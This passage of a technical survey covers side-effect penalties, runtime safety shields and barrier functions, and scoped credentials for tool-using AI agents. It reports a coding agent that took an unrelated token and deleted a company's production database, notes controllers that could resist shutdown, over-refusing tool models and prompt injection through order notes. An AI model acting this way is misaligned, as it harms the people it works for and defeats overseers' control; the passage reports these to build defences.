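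According to Lindner and colleagues, Krakovna and others proposed in 2020 to allow all offsetting and to keep rewarding the controller for as long as the task stays done. A robot that had rescued a vase would then lose reward by breaking it. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent this may also make the robot ignore other damage. Many tasks also have no single moment of completion, and a robot that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. They would prefer to use a graph of causes and effects to identify which changes are consequences of the task, then forbid the controller from undoing those changes while letting it undo others. They could describe how to do this for tasks with a definite goal but not for tasks in general.

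**Small actions can have large consequences in a chaotic world.** A step in the garden changes next month's exact weather. A controller that could predict such changes would be penalised heavily for every movement and might learn to stay still. A less detailed description of the world helps, but it will still capture some of the differences. Lindner and colleagues favour comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, averaged over all other disturbances, because a step in the garden hardly affects the probability of a storm. They knew of no one who had implemented this comparison.

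**The size of a change doesn't measure how harmful it is.** Suppose a chemical plant's controller earns reward for production and loses some for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. No value of the penalty weight λ solves this, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low one still permits the toxic waste. A penalty on change could also discourage a controller from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even at no extra cost.

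AUP partly addresses this problem, because a designer can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, such as clean water. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a robot could first learn to handle vases, to clean and to use factory equipment, and then keep those skills as auxiliary goals in a more ambitious job. Choosing goals this way makes the penalty more sensible, but the designer again faces the original difficulty of specifying everything that matters.

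**Predicted futures can be unrealistic.** To detect delayed effects, the controller predicts what would happen if it took one action and then did nothing more. A robot evaluating a jump would therefore predict that it will fail to land. Lindner and colleagues suggest predicting what would happen if the robot continued with its current policy after the jump, so that the landing is included.

**The right weight may be hard to find.** Designers often start with a high weight and reduce it until the controller does something useful. But the range of weights that are both safe and useful may be narrow, so a designer who reduces the weight in steps could go straight from a controller that does nothing to one that does damage. In the SafeLife experiments, for example, AUP worked well with a final weight of 0.1 and became more cautious at 0.5, and at higher weights the controller stopped moving.

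### Learning what people mind

The chemical plant needs information about people's preferences, and one way to get it is to ask. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method in which a controller that already does its job well learns about side effects from feedback:

1. People or some other source of feedback penalize the controller's side effects in proportion to their severity.
2. The controller learns a second reward function that predicts those penalties.
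3. It computes a new policy that reduces the predicted side effects as far as possible, without letting its expected performance on the task fall by more than a fixed amount, called the slack.

In the puddle example, the car scores −300 at full speed and −304 if it slows down. A car that has learned that people dislike being splashed would therefore slow down with a slack of 5 but keep splashing them with a slack of 3. The slack is easier to understand than β or λ because a user can state it in seconds of delay. But the method puts the task ahead of avoiding side effects, so Saisubramanian and colleagues advise against using it where a side effect could endanger someone.

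Feedback takes people's time, and it may arrive late or be biased. The controller must also be able to recognize the conditions that lead to the damage. If a car's sensors do not register puddles, complaints about splashing will not teach its controller where to slow down. In such cases a person can sometimes change the surroundings instead, for example by rolling up a rug before a robot pushes a dirty box across the room.

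A controller can also ask a person before it acts. In a method that Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed in 2018, the controller first looks for a plan that changes only the features of its environment it knows it may change. If there is no such plan, it asks which other features it may change, choosing its questions so that it needs only a few. This prevents the first accident, as long as the list of features includes everything that might get damaged.

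Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a controller could learn much about people's preferences without asking anyone, by inferring which preferences would have produced the state in which it finds the world. For example, if a vase is intact in a room that people walk through every day, they have probably been taking care to avoid it. Unlike feedback, this method requires no effort from people, and the controller can use it before taking its first action.

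The inference depends on knowing how the world works. A robot that did not know vases break when people bump into them could learn nothing from an intact one. It also depends on people having had time and reason to arrange things as they like, and a room may be messy only because nobody has tidied it. Krakovna and colleagues expect the method to cause interference where things change by themselves, because it treats the starting state as the ideal. For example, a robot might infer from a full plate of sushi that people like their plates full.

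These sources of information can be combined. A general penalty could discourage large changes from the start, and feedback could correct it where it is too strict or too lenient. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a high penalty as a signal that the controller should ask someone, so people could focus on the few actions that might need their attention.

### Attempts with language models

Little published work from 2025 and 2026 applies impact penalties to language models. A tool-using agent has an obvious way to do nothing, since the harness can skip a call. But nobody can list the possible states of a company's mailboxes and databases, and predicting how a customer will react to an email is much harder than predicting where a conveyor belt will carry a vase.

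Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP for use after training. At each step the main agent gives each possible action a usefulness score U. The options always include a cautious default, *a*₀, such as doing nothing or leaving the decision to someone else. Several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks, then score the same actions. The system picks the action with the highest value of

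U(*s*, *a*) − λₜ × Σ |*q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|,

where *q*ᵢ is the score from overseer *i*. The overseers' scores take the place of AUP's auxiliary value functions, so nobody has to list states or define rewards for them.

The system also adjusts the weight as it goes along, which addresses the difficulty of choosing one in advance. After each action it observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1, where 0 means that nothing bad happened, and sets

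λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

The user chooses α, the acceptable average loss, and η controls the size of the adjustments to the weight. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.095, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.005. One harmful action therefore cancels out 19 harmless ones, which matches the target of one harmful action in 20.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss will approach the target or fall below it, even if the agent's situations are chosen to cause trouble. They report that in a modified test of software repair, weak overseers restrained a stronger agent that was deliberately trying to do harm. They also report that in a set of games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving reward. In both experiments, the rate of violations was close to the target.

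The guarantee applies to the average loss, and it holds only if the cautious default is safe and a person or system detects each harm after it happens. Deleting a company's only customer database adds at most 1 to the total loss, so the method is better suited to frequent, minor side effects than to rare, irreversible ones.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) presents a way to estimate a language-model agent's empowerment, meaning its influence over its surroundings, from records of what it did. In earlier work, Krakovna and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that empowerment is a good basis for a side-effect penalty. If a robot destroyed one object and put another in its place, its empowerment could stay the same, so a penalty on lost empowerment would miss the damage.

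Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, train small language models on examples of good behaviour instead of using an impact penalty. They built a simulated office in which every tool is labelled with its effect, and a program uses the labels to check each run. An agent must get the user's confirmation before any destructive call, including sending email or moving money. It must also read a record before changing it, and must not repeat an action if that would have a second effect. They then trained the models on runs that followed these rules.

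One model with 4 billion parameters improved from completing 53 to 99 per cent of familiar kinds of task, and from 74 to 83 per cent of tasks in an online shop with tools that were not in its training. Kovalenko and Redchych also tried training models to avoid specific bad actions, which is more like using a penalty, but this brought no improvement beyond what the good examples had achieved.

They also saw a tool-using model fail in a similar way to a controller that stops moving. Public training data for tool use contains many standard refusals, and a small model trained on this data largely stopped calling tools. Its score on part of a standard test of tool calls fell from 88.0 to 31.4, then recovered to 84.8 after they filtered out the refusals.

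The models' careful behavior carried over only partly to new tools. The first models were not shown the effect labels and had learned to associate asking for confirmation with particular tool names, so they asked much less often in the unfamiliar shop. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

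## Checking a learned controller's actions while it runs

Training can make a controller less likely to do damage, but the controller may still choose a harmful action in a situation it has not met before. Engineers can name outcomes the machine must never cause, such as a collision, and restrict the controller's choices to avoid them. Some methods only limit how much harm the controller does on average, while stricter ones check every action before it takes effect.

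### Limits on average harm

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of each next state. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost C, which counts harm separately from the reward R. The designer sets a limit *d* and looks for the policy that solves

maximize E[Σ R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] subject to E[Σ C(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] ≤ *d*.

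Both sums run over the steps of one episode, such as a car journey, and E again stands for the average. With a separate cost, the designer doesn't have to decide how many minutes of travel time a crash is worth. But suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1. A car that crashes on one journey in ten and drives perfectly on the rest has an average cost of 0.1, so it meets the limit.

A common solution is to train the controller on R − λC, raising the weight λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. Overman and Bayati's self-adjusting weight for language-model agents works similarly. During training, the weight rises only after the controller has done harm. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) notes that such methods often work well in practice but cannot guarantee safety at any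 given time.

Large fixed penalties can also fail to keep a controller safe. In the experiments in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), controllers with a strong penalty but no check on their actions were generally less safe than those with a check, because frequent rewards outweighed the rarer bad outcomes during learning.

In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) defend limiting violations on average for machines whose behaviour is unknown and may change, because nobody can realistically promise that such a machine will never break a rule. They criticize an earlier method for reacting the same way to a near miss and a disaster. Their controller predicts how close each action will bring the machine to a violation and adds a safety margin. The margin widens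 when a prediction is too far off. If the machine also broke a limit, the margin widens more, in proportion to the severity. This bounds the long-run frequency of violations and their average severity, but permits an occasional serious one.

### Shields

A safety filter checks each action the controller proposes and replaces unsafe ones. One kind, called a shield, is built from a formal rule and a model of the environment. Engineers often write the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. For example, "the car never crashes" becomes G ¬crash, where G means "at all times" and ¬ means "not".

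*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) treats the problem as a game. The controller picks an action, and the environment picks any outcome that the model allows. The winning region contains the states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the machine in this region.

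Consider an invented car on a road divided into squares, with a wall ahead. At each step the controller can raise or lower the speed by one, up to a maximum of 3, or leave it alone. The car then moves that many squares. A program can find the winning region by working backwards:

1. It marks every state in which the car will hit the wall on the next move even if it brakes. At speed 3 the car can only slow to 2, so the program marks speed 3 with fewer than two free squares.
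2. It marks every state in which each possible action leads to a crash or to a marked state. At speed 3 with two free squares, braking uses up both squares and leaves the car at speed 2 with no room.
3. It repeats the second step until it finds nothing more to mark. The unmarked states are the winning region.

If the car is at speed 3 with five free squares ahead, holding that speed would leave it with two, which is a marked state. The shield blocks the action, even though the car could make two more moves without touching the wall. The shield interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if the car's safety could no longer be guaranteed afterwards.

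The computation grows quickly as the rules become more detailed. Cano and colleagues also want to limit acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because both can injure passengers. Their shields calculate these from successive positions, so they must store two positions for acceleration and three for jerk. With 1,000 possible positions, that makes a million combinations for acceleration and a billion for jerk. The researchers prove that, in general, a shield needs at least this much memory. They save time by applying the speed limit first and ignoring every combination that breaks it.

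### Control barrier functions

For machines that move continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function, *h*, which assigns a number to every state *x*. In the usual convention, *h*(*x*) is at least 0 in the safe set and negative outside it. Some papers reverse the sign, including *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

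The function must also satisfy a condition on how the machine moves. In every safe state, at least one available action *u* must satisfy

ḣ(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)).

Here ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes if the machine takes action *u*, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets *h* fall quickly when it is large and more slowly as it gets smaller, but never below 0. A machine that starts in the safe set and always takes actions that meet the condition will therefore stay there.

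Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, describe the usual filter as an optimization problem:

minimize ‖*u* − *k*‖² over *u*, subject to ḣ(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)).

The controller proposes action *k*. If *k* meets the condition, the filter carries it out unchanged. Otherwise, the filter carries out the permitted action closest to *k*.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 30 m away and can brake at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 400/16 = 25 m. Let *h* be the gap minus the stopping distance:

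*h* = 30 − 25 = 5 m.

The simplest filter calculates what *h* would be at the end of the proposed action. Holding speed for 0.2 seconds uses up 4 m and leaves *h* at 1 m, so the filter allows it. Holding speed for 0.5 seconds uses up 10 m and leaves *h* at −5 m, so the filter blocks it.

This simple filter lets the car keep its speed until it has to brake as hard as it can. The condition on ḣ makes it brake earlier and more gently. If *v* is the speed, *B* is the maximum braking rate and *u* is the acceleration, then

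ḣ = −*v* − *vu*/*B*.

Let α(*h*) be 2*h* per second, so that when *h* is 5 m, it may fall by at most 10 m per second. The condition becomes −20 − 20*u*/8 ≥ −10, so *u* can be at most −4. If the controller proposes to hold the car's speed, the closest permitted action is to brake at 4 m/s². As *h* approaches 0, the required braking approaches the full 8 m/s². With a multiplier larger than 2, the car would keep its speed for longer and brake harder later.

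### Backup controllers

A third design pairs the learned controller with a simple backup controller that engineers can verify. A monitor checks each action the learned controller proposes, and the backup takes over when the monitor rejects one.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain this with a train that has to stop before a point *e* on the track. The train is at position *x* with speed *v*, and can brake at rate *B* or accelerate at rate *A*. The controller makes a new choice at least every *T* seconds. The monitor allows acceleration only if

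*x* + *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/2*B* ≤ *e*.

The first three terms give the train's position after *T* seconds of acceleration, and the last gives the distance it needs to stop from its new speed. If the total is beyond *e*, the backup brakes as hard as it can. Engineers can prove, using software that checks each step, that a train following this rule will never pass *e* if it starts with enough room to stop. The proof does not depend on how the learned controller works, so developers can train the controller for speed, comfort and low energy use.

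The same rule applies to the car 30 m from an obstacle. If it accelerated at 2 m/s² for 0.2 seconds, it would travel 4.04 m and reach 20.4 m/s, then need another 26.01 m to stop. The total is 30.05 m, which is 5 cm too far, so the monitor would reject the acceleration, although holding speed would be safe.

A backup that always brakes is easy to verify but may waste time. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) notes that existing shields commonly substitute a fixed backup or a random safe action, regardless of which safe action would be best for the task. Its shield simulates the available safe actions a few steps ahead. In small grid worlds, even a short lookahead could be enough to find the best route.

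### What the guarantees assume

All these proofs concern a model of the machine, so they hold for the real machine only if it behaves like the model. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 6 m/s², its stopping distance is 400/12 = 33.3 m. The true value of *h* is then −3.3 m, so the car can't stop in time from the state that the filter treated as safe. Even if it braked fully at once, it would hit the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s. Because the filter still uses 8 m/s², it would let the car hold its speed for another 0.2 seconds before braking, and the car would then hit the obstacle at about 9.4 m/s.

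The filter also needs up-to-date observations. If the distance measurement is 0.3 seconds old, the car is 6 m closer to the obstacle than the filter calculates. The gap is then 24 m, and *h* is −1 m even on a dry road. An engineer can allow for the delay by subtracting the distance the car might have travelled since the measurement, but only if the delay has a known maximum. Guerrier and colleagues assume that their robot's filter has the obstacles' positions, and they tracked the robot itself with motion-capture cameras. Few robots outside a laboratory have such good information.

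Finally, there must always be a safe action. Feng and colleagues require the designer to prove this for every state the shield treats as safe. For the train, full braking is always an option. A car with a lorry close behind may have no safe action, because if it brakes hard enough to avoid the obstacle, the lorry could hit it. The filter's optimization problem then has no solution, so the designer must decide in advance which condition the filter may break.

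*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists this among the open problems of barrier filters, along with deadlock, where the machine stays safe but cannot finish its task. For example, if an obstacle stands directly between a robot and its goal, the safe action closest to driving straight ahead may be to stop, and the filter will then choose the same action at every later step. More freedom of movement can help. The filter in *Guided by Guardrails* can slow the robot as well as turn it, which allows tighter turns.

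### Filters that learn about their surroundings

An engineer who doesn't know how well a machine's brakes work can assume the worst, but the machine will then be slow even in good conditions. Feng and colleagues let the shield start with a cautious estimate and improve it using measurements. In one example, a train runs on tracks of unknown slope, and the shield uses the train's measured acceleration to calculate how much the slope might lengthen the stopping distance.

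Each measurement contains random error, so the shield adds a margin to its estimate. Averaging 16 independent, equally noisy measurements reduces the part of the margin due to random error to a quarter. The estimate still has a small chance of being wrong despite the margin, so the designer sets a limit on the total chance of this per episode. If the limit is one in ten million, for example, the chance of a violation in 10,000 episodes is at most one in a thousand.

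The controller can learn when to use this budget, but the shield requires it to choose measurements without seeing their values and prevents it from using the same measurement again in a later control step. Otherwise, the controller could take many readings of a slope and keep only the lowest, making a steep hill look flat.

The table gives average results from simulations. A higher task score is better, and the fixed shield never updates its first estimate.

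| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes in testing, no shield | Score, no shield | Score, adaptive shield | Score, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over a hill | 110.7 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensors | 102.7 | 0 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on regular tracks, less accurate sensors | 94.3 | 0.7 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 325.7 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
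| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987.0 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Controllers with either shield had no crashes in training or testing. The adaptive shield recovered much of the score that the fixed one lost. On the bridge task, controllers with the adaptive shield did slightly better than those with no shield, though the difference is within the variation between runs. The fixed shield made that task impossible because the robot could never learn where it was safe to cross.

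The guarantee still depends on assumptions, such as how quickly the slope can change. An expert has to write these down and prove the rules correct. Of the 32 statements the researchers had to prove, 27 needed little or no human help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, avoid the need for a handwritten model of the machine. They trained simulated robots whose mass, friction and other properties changed from one episode to the next. When the robot is near a hazard, the filter works as follows:

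1. The controller suggests several actions.
2. A neural network predicts the result of each, using the robot's recent movements to estimate its current properties.
3. The filter subtracts a margin based on the size of recent prediction errors.
4. It chooses among the actions that still look safe. If none do, it takes the one with the best safety score.

The filter made these checks in 7 to 29 per cent of steps, depending on the robot and task, and episodes took 5 to 45 per cent longer to run. The controllers were also trained to avoid risky actions. In tests outside the training range and with extra obstacles, the combined method kept violations low and lost less reward than the strictest alternatives.

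The guarantee is much weaker than Feng's. It says that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ),

where δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds the margin, and ε depends on how often the filter fails to choose a safe action. The researchers aimed for a δ of 2 per cent. If the filter always finds a safe action, ε is 0 and the robot may spend 20 steps in every 1,000 violating the rule. If ε is 0.1, the limit rises to about 118 steps. This is another limit on average harm, although the filter checks individual actions. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if people trust it outside the conditions it assumes, and they have not tested it on physical robots.

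Hamel-De le Court and colleagues address uncertain probabilities. In an invented example, the designer allows a 1 per cent chance of a crash, and a certain action may put the car on ice. The car is safe unless it reaches the ice, where even the best driving leaves a 10 per cent chance of a crash. If previous journeys suggest an 8 per cent chance of reaching the ice, the action carries a 0.8 per cent risk of a crash and seems acceptable. But if the limited data are also consistent with a 15 per cent chance of reaching the ice, the risk could be 1.5 per cent.

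The researchers' shield uses the worst probability consistent with the data, so it would block the action. If more journeys narrowed the possible range to between 7 and 9 per cent, the shield would allow the action. In their experiments, a shield that relied on single best estimates sometimes violated the safety limit. The guarantee for the researchers' shield holds only with high confidence, because the true probability may occasionally lie outside the estimated range. Their method also needs initial data from earlier runs or a simulator.

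A shield that collects its own data can be unreliable at first. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the first update to the model came after 1,000 episodes, and the most optimistic shields initially treated almost every action as safe. *ProSh* (2025) has a similar problem because its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned risk estimate, which may be poor early in training.

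The filter itself can also be learned. He et al. train a function that judges a state and an action together, so the filter needs no model while the machine is running. If they learn this function by reinforcement learning, its errors may be unbounded, and they can offer no formal guarantee. They can offer one if they start from a controller already known to be safe and can bound the remaining errors.

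*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a filter for a simulated four-legged robot. A poor step may not make the robot fall until several steps later, so a filter that checks only the next step may react too late. This filter estimates the robot's chance of staying upright over a longer period. It reduced falls but did not eliminate them, and looking further ahead made it harder to train and sometimes too cautious.

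### Taking the filter away

If the filter is active during training, it can prevent accidents that the controller would otherwise learn from. Guerrier and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The robot learned to reach the goal with the filter on, but it drove through the obstacle when they turned the filter off. The controller had learned to assign a high value to positions inside the obstacle because it had never had a collision there. A real four-wheeled robot running the same controller also drove into the obstacle's area.

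Gradually reducing the filter's influence during training gave better results. The robot first learned to reach the goal and then to avoid the obstacle, so by the end the filter hardly ever had to act. But the robot had to risk collisions to learn this, which is acceptable in a simulation but much less so with a real car. A robot that was only penalized for departing from the filter's recommended actions learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle.

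If the filter always stays on, the controller doesn't need to avoid obstacles unaided. But if the filter fails, perhaps because a sensor breaks, the machine may be more dangerous than one trained without the filter. It is therefore worth testing the controller in simulation with the filter off, and making the machine stop if the filter fails.

### What the safe set leaves out

A filter guards against only the harms that someone accounted for when defining the safe set. The braking car's *h* depends on its speed and its distance from one obstacle. If the car drives through a puddle and soaks a pedestrian, *h* may stay well above 0, and the filter will work as intended. In Kwon's experiments, a violation means coming too close to a listed hazard or leaving a permitted area, so a robot could damage something else without affecting the reported safety figures.

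The filter's own actions can also have side effects. Hard braking prevents a collision but may spill the passengers' coffee. Cano and colleagues could reduce this side effect with a limit on jerk, but only because someone had realized that sudden braking mattered.

Adding another effect to the safe set requires a way to detect it, a way to predict it, and a limit on how much is acceptable. To prevent splashing, the car would need sensors that detect puddles and pedestrians, a model of how far water travels at each speed, and a limit on how much water is acceptable. A controller's safe set doesn't cover effects that nobody listed, and rule checks on an agent's tool calls have the same gap. An impact penalty during training can discourage some of these effects, but it doesn't guarantee that they won't occur.

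Each new condition also leaves fewer permitted actions. On a narrow road with a pedestrian beside a puddle and a lorry close behind, the car may be unable to avoid both a splash and a rear-end collision. The designer would then have to rank the two conditions, and would presumably let the car splash the pedestrian.

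## Giving an agent credentials and permissions

A tool-using agent can change an external system only with a credential that the system accepts. If the refund agent's token allows refunds of up to 50 pounds, the payment service will reject a refund of 400 pounds, regardless of the model's input or reasoning. An instruction such as "never refund more than 50 pounds" only makes the larger refund less likely.

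The credential limits what the agent can do, but the agent can still issue any refund within that limit, including ones nobody requested. The limit also fails if the agent can find another credential or exploit a fault in the service, as agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

### Least privilege, ambient authority and the confused deputy

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it suits an agent that makes mistakes as well as one under attack.

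Ambient authority means permissions that a program has merely because it is running. A text editor can usually delete any file that its user can, even if the user opened it only to write a letter. By contrast, code in a capability system such as TACIT can use only the files and connections it has received.

A confused deputy is a program that someone causes to misuse its own authority. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics in a system folder, which also held the company's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

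An agent that holds its user's full login has all three problems. Suppose the shop gives the refund agent an employee's login, which can refund any order, change prices and export the customer list. The task requires only one refund and one email, so the agent has far too much privilege. Its authority is ambient because the harness attaches the same login to every call. If the model writes order 1128 instead of 1182, the payment service receives a valid request with a valid employee login. If a customer plants a demand for 400 pounds in an order note, the agent may use the employee's authority to pay it, which would make the agent a confused deputy. The shop's records would list all of these actions under the employee's name.

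### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this account the next day:

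1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage. The volume was at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of the company's services.
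4. It used the token to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. Railway's system deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds.

Crane wrote that the volume's backups were lost with it because Railway stored them in the same place. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

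Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gave the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It matches Crane's account of the token and the request but differs on what permissions Railway offered and what happened to the backups.

Crane claimed that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. But Railway's documentation, *Public API*, describes project tokens that work in only one environment of one project. Abdelwahab says the token in this case covered the whole account, and concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

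Crane was more justified in complaining that customers could not limit a token to particular operations. Months later, in the Railway forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, started by dimau, a user asked for a read-only token for an agent, and the accepted answer was that Railway has none. If Crane's domains belonged to production services, even a token limited to the production environment might have been able to delete the volume.

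Crane wrote the post before anyone had recovered the data. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. On Sunday, he announced that the data was back (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say that restoration took 30 minutes, but Cooper counts from when he and Crane made contact. By then PocketOS had been without its current data for about two days.

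The three months of bookings missing in Crane's post were therefore lost only temporarily. Abdelwahab says PocketOS has all its data again, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says Railway restored it "apparently in full". According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. But PocketOS could not have undone the deletion without Railway's staff. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) acknowledges that a volume deleted this way had "no recovery path".

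When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed rules it said it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but a model can produce a convincing explanation afterward whether or not it matches what led to the action. Although other records can confirm the request and the token, the agent's statement that it guessed is not good evidence of why it acted. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a volume through a hosting company's service is not a git command, so the agent may not have broken that rule.

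ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that Darren Guccione of Keeper Security finds the explanation revealing, but his conclusion that access control failed does not depend on it. The token gave the agent far more privilege than its task needed, and any program that could read the file could have used the token. There is no sign that an outsider led the agent to delete the volume, so this does not appear to be a confused deputy case.

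Any one of these changes would have stopped the deletion or made it easier to reverse:

| Where | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's computer | Keep the domain token somewhere the agent cannot read | The agent has no token to send |
| Token's permissions | Allow only adding and removing domains | Railway rejects the request |
| Token's lifetime | Make the token expire soon after the domain work | Railway rejects the request |
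| Harness | Block requests to Railway's production systems during staging tasks | The request never reaches Railway |
| Railway's confirmation rules | Require approval through a channel the agent cannot use | The volume stays until a person approves |
| Railway's deletion process | Keep deleted volumes for 48 hours | PocketOS can restore the volume itself |
| Backups | Keep a recent copy elsewhere, under a different credential | PocketOS loses only the changes made since that copy |

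Within a week, Railway extended its 48-hour window for undoing deletions to the older interface the agent had used. The dashboard already had this window. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. An agent with a broad token can still take a database offline, but the database's owner has two days to notice and restore it.

### Issuing credentials for one task

A developer can apply least privilege to an agent with the following procedure:

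1. Give the agent its own identity, separate from any employee's.
2. For each request, work out which actions the agent needs and which objects they apply to.
3. Have an authorization server, a program that issues tokens, check that both the employee and the agent may take those actions.
4. Issue a token that covers only those actions and expires within minutes.
5. Have software outside the model attach the token to each permitted call.
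6. Cancel the token when the task ends.

It is widely accepted that an agent needs a separate identity. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) propose that each agent have exactly one identifier for permission checks and audit records. With a separate identity, the shop can tell whether the employee or the agent sent a refund, and can block the agent without locking the employee out. Kasselman and colleagues also propose recording the user the agent is acting for, so that the employee's name is kept alongside the agent's.

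A separate identity can create a confused deputy if it has permissions that the user lacks. Suppose a trainee may refund up to 20 pounds and the agent's account may refund up to 50. If the payment service checks only the agent's account, the trainee can get around the limit by asking the agent for a 40-pound refund. The permissions should instead be

permitted = E ∩ A ∩ T,

where E is what the employee may do, A is what the agent may do for anyone, T is what the task needs, and ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets. The trainee's request then fails because a refund of 40 pounds is not in E.

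*Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026), from the data company Snowflake, describes a limit that administrators can set on agents' permissions. An agent gets only the permissions that the user already has and the limit allows. The limit applies only while an agent is active, so users keep their normal access when they work without one.

Working out T requires permissions for individual actions. Qovery (2026), which sells tools for running software in the cloud, points out that a role with permission to modify an environment can often delete it too. A person can judge when to use the extra permission, but Qovery does not expect an agent to, so Qovery's new tokens list each permitted action.

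For the refund, the payment token could have this scope:

```
issued to:       refund-agent
acting for:      employee 27
accepted by:     payment service
action:          refund
order:           1182
maximum total:   40.00 GBP
valid:           14:00 to 14:10, 7 October 2026
```

With this token, the agent cannot refund another order or pay 400 pounds. The limit applies to the total, so the agent cannot pay 40 pounds twice. The payment service has to track that total, because the token does not change when money moves. The agent would need separate tokens to read order 1182 and to send one message to its buyer, so the email service never receives a token that can move money.

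The scope is only as good as the information used to write it. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to work out which permissions the agent's task needs, but their draft does not cover how to do this. As with the rules for McCann's gate, the order number should come from somewhere other than the model, such as the order page the employee has open. The email token can restrict who receives a message, but not what the agent promises in it.

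### Keeping secrets away from the model

Kasselman and colleagues say that the language model must not have access to credentials, because a prompt injection could make it disclose or misuse them. To request a refund, for example, the model writes `refund(1182, 40.00)`, and a separate process adds the token and sends the request to the payment service. If the agent has a shell, that process must run where the shell cannot read its files or memory. The process must also remove the token from any error message it returns to the model.

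Keys left in project files can leak even if the agent never uses them. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that the coding assistant Grok Build was uploading entire code repositories to storage controlled by its developer, SpaceXAI. The company promised to delete the data, but customers whose repositories held passwords or keys may have to replace them. Rashidi describes a now-fixed flaw in Claude Code that let a malicious project steal Anthropic keys before the user had said whether to trust it.

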